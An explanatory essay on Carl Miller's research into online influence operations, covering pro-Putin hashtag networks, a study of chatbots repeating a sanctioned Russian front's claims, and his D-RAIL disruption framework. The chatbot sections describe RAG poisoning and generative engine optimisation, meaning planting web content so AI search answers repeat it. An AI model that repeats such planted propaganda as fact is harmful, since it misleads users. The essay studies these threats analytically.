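# Carl Miller on information warfare as a permanent condition of online life

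## What does Miller mean by information warfare, and why does he expect it to last?

Carl Miller is a British researcher and writer who studies how the internet changes who holds power. He argues that states, political movements and businesses now run campaigns of manipulation online all the time, and that these campaigns will spread because they cost little and are rarely punished. He founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) at Demos, a London think tank, in 2011 and CASM Technology, a commercial analytics firm, in 2014, according to *Carl Miller*, a profile by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and where he is a senior fellow. The centre brought together researchers from Demos and technologists from the University of Sussex. In 2018 he published *The Death of the Gods*, a book on power in the digital age, and then took some of its stories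 to BBC television, according to *Carl Miller on Wikipedia Wars* (2019), an interview in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. By March 2020 the consultancy that grew out of the centre had worked with more than 20 organisations, including the Cabinet Office, according to the University of Sussex's *What's on WhatsApp* (2020). Miller therefore gains when governments and companies take online manipulation seriously, so his claims about the size of the threat need close scrutiny, though this is no reason to dismiss his evidence.

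### The terms

Miller uses "information warfare" to mean conflict that treats information as a place where the fighting happens. This goes further than the long-standing military use of leaflets, rumours and broadcasts to help win battles elsewhere. In *Information Warfare* (2022), an interview with the law firm Mishcon de Reya, he set information alongside air, sea, land and space, as a metaphorical space that a combatant has to dominate to win any kind of conflict.

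An influence operation is a planned, coordinated effort to change what a chosen audience believes, feels or does. Disinformation is false information spread on purpose. In a talk recorded at the University of Oxford (2022), a speaker distinguished it from misinformation, such as the false claims an uncle might repeat at Christmas dinner, and from malinformation, which is often true but serves a malicious purpose.

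Miller sees disinformation as only one tactic of influence operations. He told Mishcon de Reya that a campaign can warp people's picture of the world by amplifying some true stories and crowding out others, and that he and his colleagues often find campaigns that do this. He says the operations mostly confirm what people already believe, then appeal to their anger, humour and loyalty to friends.

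The European Union's term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), also focuses more on behaviour than on whether content is false. On the *Information Warfare* page of his website, Miller describes FIMI campaigns as the information front of hybrid warfare, which combines military force with other means such as cyberattack and propaganda. FIMI covers only foreign actors, but much of what Miller calls information warfare is domestic.

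### From image boards to armies

Miller set out his argument in a November 2018 article for Wired, based on a 2017 visit to the British Army's 77th Brigade, and in two undated essays. One, for the speakers' agency JLA, looks back on the Covid lockdowns and so dates from 2020 or later. The other, *Fake News and Future Warfare*, appeared in a report by the law firm Carter-Ruck and gives his fullest account of the history.

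That history starts on 4chan, an anonymous image board that a teenager, Chris Poole, set up in 2003. Its users resented the companies and ordinary people arriving on "their" internet and set out to learn how to seize attention. They rigged TIME magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people so that Poole came first. They also used fake accounts to make hashtags trend, built forged websites and pushed corporate sites down the search rankings. Political consultants and viral advertisers then copied the methods, and a murkier trade in bots, spam and fake accounts grew up. Militaries followed, and Miller cites a 2014 British Army memo, *Warfare in the Information Age*, a Russian military doctrine of December 2014 and a NATO doctrine of 2009.

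The evidence does not support such a neat order of events. NATO had a doctrine for information operations five years before the British memo, and the Oxford speaker placed Russian disinformation within "active measures", a broad practice that also includes forgery and covert action. Soldiers and spies already knew how to deceive people. 4chan plausibly showed that a few people with no budget could do it too, through a website's polls, trending lists and search rankings.

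The passages Miller quotes from the doctrines also don't go as far as his claim that information is itself a theatre of war. The NATO passage is about weakening an enemy's will to continue. The British memo presented information as a way to make up for having fewer soldiers and vehicles, and the Russian doctrine listed it beside military, political and economic measures. All three treat information as a tool that supports a wider campaign, though they do show that armed forces on both sides had moved it towards the centre of their planning.

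Miller writes in the Carter-Ruck essay that an information attack is trivially cheap and technically simple compared with a tank or a missile. In the Wired article he adds that lying takes much less effort than rebuttal, which gives attackers the advantage. Someone can invent a story in minutes, but refuting it means finding out what happened and then reaching the same audience.

The inference has a gap, because a lie that is easy to make succeeds only if it also persuades people, and the ease of making it is no evidence that it will. People can also defend against lies without rebutting them. In *The Dead Don't Click Back*, an opinion piece about fake quotations that circulated on Facebook in Kosovo in 2026, Hoxha argues that people who ignore such posts let the algorithm bury them, which takes no effort. Miller told The Signpost that Wikipedia was "stunningly good" at protecting itself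 from vandalism, though he doubted that its volunteers could outlast a patient group backed by a state. He has since changed his 2018 position considerably, and now holds that influence is harder to achieve than to stop.

Miller writes that international law does not describe this form of warfare and that international norms do not limit it. Domestic law restrains democracies more than autocracies, so in his view the practice inherently favours authoritarian states. Perpetrators also run little risk. Miller told Mishcon de Reya that much of the activity is legal and that there is very little case law, so a researcher who uncovers an operation can do little more than ask a platform to remove it or try to educate the public.

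The difficulty of attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation, makes punishment even harder. Miller told The Signpost that independent researchers and journalists find attribution almost impossible when a state is acting covertly. A treaty would need every state to conclude that information warfare harms them all, and he was unsure that it does.

He therefore concludes in the JLA essay that information warfare "will spread" from presidential elections to local ones, from politics to attacks on companies and brands, and on to financial and medical information. Miller does not use the word "permanent" in these essays and interviews, but it summarises his reasoning. His argument rests on incentives, so it leaves open the possibility that the practice would shrink if someone weakened them. He told Mishcon de Reya that he hoped for "a peace in information".

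### States, movements and businesses

Miller's main example of a state engaged in information warfare is his own, Britain. The British Army created the 77th Brigade in 2015, and press reports collected in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2015) described a force of about 1,500 "social media warriors". In practice it was smaller, with about 200 regulars and 270 reservists in May 2018, according to *77th Brigade*, a page kept by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. *77 Brigade and Orde Wingate's Real Heirs*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the brigade's official purpose as non-violent warfare through psychological operations, in the field and on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Miller found soldiers there studying audiences, analysing social media data and producing video, using language he knew from digital marketing.

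Miller found a more aggressive model in the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Working from leaked slides, he describes tools for changing the results of online polls, as 4chan's users had done to TIME's, inflating a website's traffic and posting on Facebook under other people's names. The slides list capabilities, some of them still in development, but don't show how often anyone used them. Even so, the slides complicate Miller's claim about law. The law may have limited whom JTRIG could target and determined who had to approve its operations, but it did not stop a democracy from building the tools.

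In Miller's account, democracies also practise information warfare, and many of the operations he lists have nothing to do with foreign enemies. The Carter-Ruck essay cites 448 million social media posts that China's government had people write to distract its own public, bots that flooded Mexican hashtags about corruption, and salaried commentators who defended President Duterte in the Philippines. It also cites a Freedom House survey of 65 countries, which found paid pro-government commentators in 30 of them and political bots in 20. These figures are good evidence that the practice is common. They don't establish that a government manipulating its own citizens is waging war on them, and the older word "propaganda" would cover most of what these governments do.

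As examples of movements, Miller points to the fringe medical and political groups that described the Covid lockdowns as a plot by shadowy elites. He investigated them with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue for the BBC's technology programme Click, and found that many had far-right leanings, according to the BBC's *Covid-19*. The institute's *COVID-19 Disinformation Briefing No.3* reports that 34 websites known for hosting disinformation drew 80 million interactions on public Facebook between January and April 2020, while posts linking to the World Health Organization's site drew 6.2 million.

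The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because it sets 34 sites against one. Each disinformation site drew about 2.4 million interactions on average, well under half the WHO's figure. An interaction also doesn't necessarily indicate belief, since people comment on things to mock them. And a crowd of sincere believers does not fit the definition of an influence operation, which requires planning and coordination. Miller is aware of this, and in the JLA essay he writes of centrally controlled actors merging with wholly self-directed ones. That is probably accurate, but it makes it hard to say where the concept ends. Kim Sengupta reported in The Independent that the government was also involved, using the 77th Brigade against coronavirus conspiracy theories.

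One of the businesses Miller (2018) describes was run by a young Kosovan he calls Burim. He owned Facebook pages on religion, dieting and abandoned places that could together reach nearly a million people. He had bought one of them, built on authentic religious posts, for 2,000 euros. Seven employees filled the pages with stories taken from other sites, and each story led to one of about a dozen websites where automated exchanges sold advertising space by the visitor. Burim, who said "I just care about traffic," had not read most of what he published.

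Miller later returned with a camera crew to see whether Facebook's promised crackdown had worked. In his BBC article *Meeting Kosovo's clickbait merchants*, he reports that income had fallen from about 600 euros a day to about 100 as Facebook kept closing pages, and that the content had shifted from politics towards celebrity gossip and gore. The trade continued because 100 euros a day was still many times the seven that one merchant had earned as a waiter. In closed groups, the merchants sold each other pages with large followings, fake accounts and advice on evading enforcement.

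Much of this relies on the accounts of a few anonymous men. One source, the Government of Canada's *Fake for profit*, a chapter on the business of disinformation, draws mainly on one interview with a Kosovan also called Burim. Still, one company's enforcement apparently cut the reported income by five-sixths, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that offence beats defence. Burim was not conducting information warfare by Miller's definition, because he did not care what his readers believed. Businesses like his matter to the argument because they hold audiences and fake accounts that a state or a campaign can buy.

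### How the forecasts have fared

Miller put no dates on his forecasts, so they are hard to prove wrong, though events could confirm them. Two of the things he forecast were also already happening when he wrote. He said so about attacks on corporate reputation, and the same essay describes websites producing health disinformation in industrial quantities.

Local elections provide a fairer test of Miller's forecast. Days before Chicago's mayoral vote in February 2023, an account posing as a news outlet posted faked audio of one candidate, Paul Vallas. This shows the technique being used in a city election, but a single clip is not the kind of organised campaign Miller had in mind. The best-known case in finance predates the forecast. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices dropped for a few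 minutes. Neither case shows that sustained operations against local elections or markets have become routine.

The evidence is better for attacks on the reputation of organisations. Miller says that research he and CASM Technology carried out with the BBC World Service, released in October 2026, uncovered significant Russian efforts to discredit and impersonate the broadcaster. He has also reported attempts to manipulate the answers of AI models, a target that was not on his list. His general prediction that information warfare would spread has held up better than his list of specific targets.

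### Is "war" the right word?

Tim Hwang (2020) makes the best-developed case against military vocabulary in *Deconstructing the Disinformation War*, an essay for MediaWell, a research project on disinformation. Hwang, who helped to organise a conference advertised as being on the front lines of the information wars, came to think that such language misleads people about the problem and leads them to poor remedies.

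He objects first that the language makes disinformation the enemy, which is an abstraction nobody can defeat. The vagueness lets people avoid stating what they want, which may be to regulate Facebook, to thwart Russian intelligence or to treat certain political beliefs as illegitimate. Only half of this applies to Miller, who rejects the focus on falsehood and in later work names particular operations as the target. But he too has trouble defining his subject. He told Mishcon de Reya that he gropes between "information operations", "information warfare" and "disinformation" because no word properly captures it. A term that covers the 77th Brigade, lockdown sceptics and Burim is also very broad.

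Hwang's complaint about control is more convincing. He argues that talk of war implies generals, and so credits a few masterminds with a power over opinion that the evidence does not support. He calls the evidence that Russian interference materially influenced the 2016 American election "mixed at best", and notes that experiments on finely targeted advertising do not show significant changes in behaviour. People who run campaigns and people who sell protection against them both profit from the belief that campaigns work, and Miller's company sells protection. In the JLA essay, Miller calls our attention "a form of territory" and writes of hidden actors who shape what we think and who we are, which treats the audience as almost passive. His claim that operations confirm existing beliefs is more modest and easier to believe, but it is unclear how much an operation changes if its audience already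 agreed with it.

Hwang also argues that talk of war wrongly implies an earlier peace, since well-funded deception is nothing new, and a future victory, which nobody can describe. This criticism only partly applies to Miller. He writes of the collapse of mainstream sources of truth, which suggests something better came before, but he has also warned against nostalgia for a biased press controlled by barons. The peace he hopes for is a future in which states stop militarising information. That hope is in tension with his wish, in the same interview, that Britain would use offensive cyber operations against the infrastructure behind these campaigns.

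Hwang proposes climate as a metaphor instead of war. Societies manage pollution without ever defeating it, and they prepare for storms they cannot predict by building levees and training emergency services. He agrees with Miller that disinformation is cheap to make and will get cheaper, which matters most for how long the problem will last. The two metaphors suit different parts of Miller's material. Climate describes the lockdown groups and the Kosovan clickbait well, since nobody commanded either and both grew out of the way platforms reward attention. It describes JTRIG badly, because that unit had staff, targets and a chain of command, and anyone who wanted to stop such a unit would need to know who was in it.

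## What have his investigations found, and how strong is the evidence?

Much of Miller's case rests on two investigations. In 2022 he and his colleagues at CASM mapped the accounts behind a burst of pro-Russian posts on Twitter. In July 2026 he and two researchers at Demos reported that AI chatbots repeat claims made by a Russian front organisation. Both studies are good evidence that the material circulates. But the Twitter study could not establish who was responsible, and the chatbot study leaves open whether anyone set out to fool AI systems. Neither study measured whether people changed their minds.

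### The pro-Putin hashtags

On 2 and 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the hashtags #IStandWithPutin and #IStandWithRussia trended on Twitter in several countries. Other researchers quickly found signs of fakery. One of them, Marc Owen Jones, reported bots and noticed that some profile pictures also appeared in dating scams. Twitter then removed some accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. CASM's later paper, *#IStandWithRussia #IStandWithPutin*, examined what else the accounts posted about and left the question of fakery to this earlier work.

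The team collected 349,779 tweets and retweets containing either hashtag, from 128,597 users. It then downloaded up to 200 of each user's most recent tweets, almost 22 million in all, and kept only the 9,907 accounts that had used either hashtag in at least five of them. Miller told Tushar Dhara in an interview for the Indian news site The Wire that 23 million tweets contained the hashtags, but the paper shows that nearly all of that total was the users' other posts.

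A language model then turned each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for tweets with similar meanings. CASM averaged each account's lists to get its position on the map. It measured the likeness of two accounts with positions a and b by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The team kept the strongest links between accounts, about 250,000 in all, and used an algorithm to find groups with many strong links inside them and few to the outside. About 90% of the linked accounts fell into eight groups. Three analysts divided up 100 accounts from the core of each group and read between 100 and 250 messages from each account.

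This map can place two accounts together even if they have never interacted, whereas most maps of Twitter show who follows or retweets whom. It also draws on what the accounts posted when they were not discussing Russia.

| Group, as CASM describes it | Accounts | Median followers | Retweets per original tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African and Nigerian | 1,441 | 220 | 2.11 |
| Indian, mainly English | 1,314 | 18 | 4.45 |
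| Multilingual "spam net" | 1,128 | 7 | 3.89 |
| Predominantly South African | 1,010 | 241 | 0.50 |
| South and South-East Asian | 736 | 23 | 0.55 |
| Indian, Hindi and English | 566 | 79 | 4.54 |
| Pakistani and some Iranian (Urdu, Sindhi, Farsi) | 474 | 75.5 | 2.57 |
| Tamil | 228 | 62 | 4.15 |

Activity rose slightly on the day of the invasion and then jumped around 2 March, when the UN General Assembly voted to condemn it. Posts about Russia fell sharply over the following days.

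The "spam net" is the easiest group to judge. About 28% of its accounts were created in 2022, with bursts of new ones on the day of the invasion and the day of the vote. On 2 March about 70% of the group's posts contained words such as "Putin" or "Ukraine", and unlike the other groups, it had no other major theme. CASM suggests that someone may have built this network specifically to push the hashtags, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits as well.

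The Indian groups are harder to interpret. In the Hindi and English group, about four posts in five were retweets, mostly of messages supporting Narendra Modi and his party, the BJP. For two days, many of these accounts switched to English-language memes backing the invasion, then went back to Indian politics. Between 11 and 18 March, 94% of them posted about *The Kashmir Files*, a new Hindi film. CASM speculates that they belonged to a network that sells retweets to any paying client. But Modi praised the film that month, so real BJP supporters would also have had plenty to post about it.

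Miller put more weight on the Tamil group, which opposed the BJP but shared the same memes on the same days as the BJP's supporters. He told Dhara that such a break from an account's usual behaviour is a sign that the account is inauthentic. Later in the interview he said he had been surprised by how common sympathy for Russia and distrust of NATO were across Indian politics. If he is right about that, supporters of rival parties could have shared the same popular memes without anyone directing them.

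The predominantly South African group looks the most genuine. Its members wrote two original tweets for every retweet, and they posted selfies, family pictures and videos of themselves talking to the camera, all of which would be hard to fake in bulk. They celebrated former president Jacob Zuma and expressed anti-colonial solidarity with Russia. One participant, who claimed to be Zuma's daughter, had more than 196,000 followers.

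The method also accounts for part of the pattern. CASM's main analysis used a model built for English, which probably separated Hindi and Tamil posts by their script more than by their meaning. A multilingual model produced much the same groups, so the map doesn't depend on one model, but language may still have hidden other things the accounts had in common.

In the interview, Miller called the activity "inauthentic for sure", but CASM had written in its paper that outside researchers rarely have the data to settle such questions, and that some of the enthusiasm was very likely real. "I don't have any proof that this is controlled by Russia," he told Dhara, adding that data science could never settle who ran the accounts. He thought only that the activity fitted the Russian playbook.

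He mainly concluded that the information war was not being fought in the West. Commentators in Britain and America believed Ukraine was winning it because they saw no pro-Russian posts themselves, which Miller called complacent. The memes focused on NATO expansion, Western hypocrisy and solidarity among the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The most shared post reminded readers of Russia's past support for India at the UN. CASM found few accounts presented as American, British or European, and few messages aimed at people there.

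CASM suggests that the accounts may have seemed to come from India and Africa just because sellers of fake engagement had such accounts in stock. The content of the memes counts against this, since a campaign aimed at Texas would not praise Russia's record on votes about India. But the study covers only two hashtags on one platform. It supports the view that somebody was addressing Asia and Africa, and doesn't show what Russia was doing in the West by other means.

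The case also fitted Miller's view, learned from people who run such operations, that they mostly work on existing beliefs. He said in the interview that the most successful ones have a truth at their core, and here it was that many Indians distrust Western military intervention. The memes CASM collected support his view.

### Testing the chatbots

In the later investigation, *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine asked whether AI systems treat the Foundation to Battle Injustice as a legitimate source. The foundation presents itself as a human rights charity, but its founder was already known to be Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. He set it up in 2021, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

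The concern arises because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. They do this to give current answers, since a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge body of text during training, and that information can be months or years old. The chatbot adds passages from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model then uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

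In *AI Manipulation*, a summary on his website, Miller (2026) uses "RAG poisoning" to mean placing material on the open web so that these searches will pick it up and the model will repeat it. An attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. The commercial counterpart is generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting a client's content retrieved or cited in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 companies in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that sellers in China offer GEO tools openly on shopping sites for roughly $520 to $4,765 per three-month subscription, and that one provider guaranteed clients a top-three placement on any AI platform. Miller worries that hostile states could easily borrow what GEO companies are learning, though he does not accuse the companies of working for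 them.

The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles, wrote prompts based on them in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 responses from five models. The narratives included claims that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products and that President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining was draining the country's power grid. In the Euronews report *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien names four of the models as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Mistral Small 3.2. The fifth came from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

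In 16.6% of responses, the model served the operation's aim by endorsing the claim or repeating it uncritically as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning the user about the sanctioned source. About 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. All five models cited the Foundation favourably at least once. When asked about the human meat, GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the Foundation's articles as evidence.

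The first two figures together cover nearly half the answers, but not all of those answers necessarily spread propaganda. A response could count toward the 30.9% because it left out the Foundation's background, which is a failure of sourcing and may not mislead anyone about the facts. The 3,000 responses are also less varied than they may appear. If they were spread evenly, each model made four attempts at each narrative in each language, and all 50 narratives come from ten articles by one outlet.

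Two of the companies objected to the choice of models. OpenAI told Euronews that the one tested had since been retired and had been available only to developers, never as part of the public ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished between a raw model, where the user controls the settings, and its finished product Vibe Work, which has reasoning and context checks built in. These objections are reasonable, as Miller describes the five as frontier models, but names such as "Mini", "Small" and "Flash" usually mark a company's cheaper versions. However, developers also build products for the public on cheap models, which weakens the objections.

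### The objections

The most detailed criticism is flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, an angry blog post. It accepts that chatbots asked leading questions play along with made-up stories roughly one time in six, but disputes that the study shows Russia rigging websites to cause this.

The blog objects that the researchers wrote every prompt themselves, starting from the falsehoods, which matches Nilsson-Julien's description of the design. The result still has some value, since someone who has seen a rumour about human meat might well ask a chatbot about it. But the 16.6% only estimates how often these models fail once a user raises one of the Foundation's stories, not how often users do so. The blog also notes that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got exactly 16.6% in a 2025 test of Australian election falsehoods, and suggests that the shared design produces the number, though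 a single coincidence is weak evidence for that.

The blog's point about page settings is stronger. Miller reports that 98% of the Foundation's audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and he treats this as part of a systematic effort to be found by machines. The blog identifies the setting as "max-snippet:-1", which lets search engines display any amount of a page's text, and says that a standard WordPress plugin adds it automatically. The web pages for Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026) and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) have the same setting in their code. Neither organisation is trying to poison a chatbot, so the 98% figure is not evidence of intent.

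Miller also points to the style of the Foundation's articles, which are dense with statistics, rarely hedge and contain invented chains of attribution. He argues that models mistake these features for authority. The models cited the Foundation's content through 437 different links across a cluster of sites, so one source looked like many, and no plugin does that by default. But a propagandist writing for human readers would also want to sound certain and well sourced, and people were building networks of fake sites to climb the search rankings long before chatbots existed. The evidence shows that the outlet wants its claims to spread, but it is less clear that it had AI in mind.

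Another objection on the blog is that the researchers never established whether a model repeated a story because it had just found it on the web or because the story was in its training data. Only the first would be RAG poisoning. The 437 links suggest that searches were finding the material, although models can also reproduce web addresses from their training data. The researchers could check by asking the same questions with search switched off or the suspect sites blocked.

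*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the British non-profit Global Disinformation Index, came close to running that check. The researchers blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched answers. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim barely differed, at 10 and 13. The Index acknowledges that the sample is too small to be conclusive. If a larger test found the same, it would mean that these claims also reach the model by other routes, such as sites that weren't blocked, its training or the wording of the question.

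### Why the failure rates differ so much

Other studies have produced rates from 5% to about 70%. Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues at Manchester and Bern published the lowest in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025. They were checking NewsGuard's claim that chatbots repeated stories from a pro-Kremlin network of sites 33% of the time. According to flyingpenguin's summary, the chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, usually with a warning. Almost all the citations came when a prompt matched a story found only on the network.

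They blamed data voids, subjects on which so little reliable material exists that a search returns whatever anyone has published. On this account, a search for a story that only one network has covered will return that network's version without anyone needing to trick the system.

The Global Disinformation Index got its much higher figures by asking only about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the Index found reported only in Russian state-aligned media. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

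Claude's careful answer and Mistral's flat yes both count as "repeated". Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These shares are much closer to the 16.6% in Miller's study, which also counted only answers that helped the operation. So most of the gap between 17% and 70% is due to differences in what the researchers counted, while much of the gap between 5% and 70% is due to differences in the questions they asked.

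Results also depend on which AI product is tested. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), a test for the American broadcaster NPR, used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Miller's result is plausible for cheap models answering questions about obscure stories, but it is a poor guide to what most people see when they ask a leading chatbot about a well-covered event.

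### Do operations change minds?

All these studies measure what an operation puts out or what a machine repeats. None of them tracks what readers believed before and after seeing the material. There is no agreed way to do this for a whole country, according to CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, which sets out to develop one.

The timing of the hashtags allows a rough check of Miller's suggestion that the campaign may have aimed to make the invasion look popular in countries whose diplomats were undecided before the UN vote. Both of the African groups peaked on 3 March, the day after the vote. India had already abstained on a Security Council resolution about the invasion on 25 February, before the hashtags took off. If the aim was to influence votes, much of the effort came too late, and India's government already held the position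 that the memes encouraged.

There is stronger evidence that the hashtags changed what people saw. They trended, and Twitter's lists of trends are mostly regional, so users in India saw them whether or not they followed any of the accounts. Some of the apparent enthusiasm came from the network amplifying itself, because 18 of the 50 most amplified accounts were part of it. Miller described accounts with about 70 followers getting 10,000 retweets for a single meme, but if most of those retweets came from other fake accounts, few people may have read it.

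Miller thinks most operations work on beliefs people already hold. Such an operation can still make a view look more common than it is, or keep a grievance in the news. But a survey of opinion, an obvious test of whether the operations work, can't settle the question under his theory, because finding no change would not show that they had failed.

AI answers could work differently, because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not have an opinion about it yet. Data voids are mostly subjects that few people ask about, which limits their use to a propagandist, but breaking news is an exception. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots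 Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A scandal invented that week has no earlier coverage to contradict it, and many voters have a reason to look it up. That makes this case a more serious warning than the stories about human meat, though it doesn't show whether the AI answers affected how anyone voted.

Exaggerating the effects can itself help propagandists. flyingpenguin points out that Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, cites Western research as proof that RT works. A propagandist can use a British report in the same way to justify a budget, even if the propaganda persuaded no one.

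## How would Miller disrupt influence operations?

Miller wants democracies to spend less effort on chasing lies and more on going after the organisations that run influence operations. He set out this strategy in *Directing Responses Against Illicit Influence Operations (D-RAIL)* (2024), an essay for EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that researches disinformation. Defenders identify the activities an operation depends on, then make each one slower, riskier or more expensive. The well-documented Russian campaign known as Doppelganger suggests that this approach gives defenders legal tools that fact-checking does not, but that a well-funded operation can survive them.

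### Why "disinformation" is the wrong target

Miller traces the mistaken assumption that illicit influence means untruth to the 2016 American election. "Fake news" first meant spam sites posing as news outlets, but the term came to include things that were neither fake nor news. He argues that most online lies, such as someone exaggerating their height on Tinder, don't merit a national response, and that much of what threatens democracies isn't a lie. He describes campaigns that used bear memes to praise Putin's strength, and others that attacked experts by picking out errors in scientific journals and showing their audience little else.

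The word "disinformation" steers people towards remedies for lies, such as media literacy, fact-checking and pressure on platforms to remove false posts. Miller thinks these are good for society but can't by themselves stop a campaign that tells the truth selectively. Defenders can still act against such a campaign's staff, suppliers and budget, whether or not its posts are true. Miller's website lists an article for World Politics Review titled *Focusing on 'disinformation' causes more problems than it solves*. Others have since made a similar case, including Kumpas, whose November 2025 talk *Shifting the Perception* called for a shift in focus from problematic content to manipulative behaviour.

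Alicia Wanless of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, started from the same complaint a year before Miller but reached a different conclusion. In *There Is No Getting Ahead of Disinformation Without Moving Past It* (2023), she argues that nobody agrees on what disinformation is, and that attempts to stamp it out soon become political. She also faults policies aimed at particular threats, including Russia, because governments rarely consider how each intervention affects everything else. Charles I of England banned rumours about himself, but propaganda kept arriving from Scotland and Europe, and he failed to notice that rising literacy and a new postal service had changed his public. When platforms banned conspiracy theorists during the pandemic, followers often kept spreading their message. Wanless wants researchers to model the whole information environment before governments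 experiment on it.

D-RAIL partly meets her concerns, since Miller prefers narrow action against one campaign to measures that affect everybody, and he asks defenders to check for side effects. It doesn't deal with the conditions that give a campaign its audience, because removing an operation would leave in place the beliefs it exploited. But modelling a whole information environment could take many years, while a web company can take down a forged newspaper now.

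### The chain of influence

Miller adapted his chain from a ten-link model in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* by Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), who drew on the work of Meta's threat investigators. They reason that all online operations, from espionage to the sale of fake sunglasses, have to take some of the same practical steps, such as getting an internet address and an email account, so investigators can look for the earliest step they can detect. In one of their examples, an operation sets up accounts through an obscure email provider and gives them computer-generated faces. A platform that learns to spot this combination may be able to remove the next batch of accounts before they post.

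Miller reduced the model to eight links and broadened it to cover offline influence, including television stations and political parties. He suggests several ways to break each link, without endorsing any in particular.

| Link | What the operation does | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire assets | Obtains accounts, servers, web domains or companies | Report the abuse to the firms that supply them |
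| Establish identities | Builds a brand, or hides behind stolen pictures and front companies | Tell co-opted influencers and journalists whose interests they are serving |
| Gather information | Studies the audience's attitudes, language and media | Have polling firms check who their customers are |
| Coordinate | Manages staff and suppliers, perhaps through Telegram or a military chain of command | Share information between platforms to expose accounts working together |
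| Capture an audience | Advertises, recruits or manipulates search results | Hold new adverts briefly so that platforms can verify them |
| Exploit its attention | Works on beliefs, emotions, friendships or loyalties | Warn people about the messages in advance ("prebunking") |
| Ensure longevity | Raises money, keeps its access and deters investigators | Report its sites to indexes that advertisers use to avoid funding disinformation |
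| Learn and evolve | Measures its results and changes tactics | Alert research firms that the operation is using them |

Miller concedes that information-gathering is difficult to disrupt, and an operation's efforts to learn are also mostly hidden. He has more hope of stopping operations as they try to capture an audience, because they must then show themselves and compete for busy people's attention. For the stage when they exploit that attention, he suggests measures that include debunking and counter-messaging. D-RAIL therefore still gives fact-checkers a role, though a smaller one.

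The steps are also less fixed than the word "chain" implies. Nimmo and Hutchins write that some operators skip phases, and they restrict their model to activity that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. Miller, however, writes that campaigns must do things "in a particular order", and he includes internal management and learning, which outsiders seldom see. Anyone filling in all eight links will have to guess at some. Miller accepts this, saying that any description of a chain will mix data with judgement.

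### Choosing and measuring responses

Once defenders have described the chain, they look for its weak points and judge each possible response by five criteria. They ask whether it fits democratic values, is practical to deliver, works at the necessary speed and scale, and is affordable, and what unintended effects it might have. Miller took these criteria partly from APEASE, a checklist used in behavioural science.

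They then track what the operation is doing, how it affects its audience, and whether their responses are working. Miller expects measurements of the effect on the audience to be the least certain, because many other things influence people at the same time. It is easier to count the accounts an operation has lost, or to find out what share of its intended audience has learned who is behind a false identity.

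The results would go into two databases. One would hold the known assets, companies, finances and methods of each operation. The other would record every response that defenders had evaluated, with its cost, its risks, the circumstances and whether it succeeded. Miller points to existing work on the first by the FIMI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre on foreign manipulation, but names no equivalent for the second.

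No single organisation could do all this. Governments have unique legal powers, journalists and open-source investigators can find out who is behind a campaign, and civil society groups can reach communities that officials can't. To work together, they would need a common vocabulary, such as the DISARM catalogue of tactics and responses, and compatible systems for sharing data. They would also need more information from platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act should help them get.

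*D-RAIL* (Miller, 2025), the published summary of a talk Miller gave in November 2024, again lists coordination among its key points, along with "asymmetrical" responses. By this he means answering propaganda with sanctions, lawsuits and exposure. His ethical principles rule out answering it with deception. Miller asks who should run D-RAIL but doesn't answer. This is a serious omission, because members of a coalition will want different things. The police may want a fake site left online while they trace its owner, but the newspaper it imitates will want it taken down.

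### Applying the chain to Doppelganger

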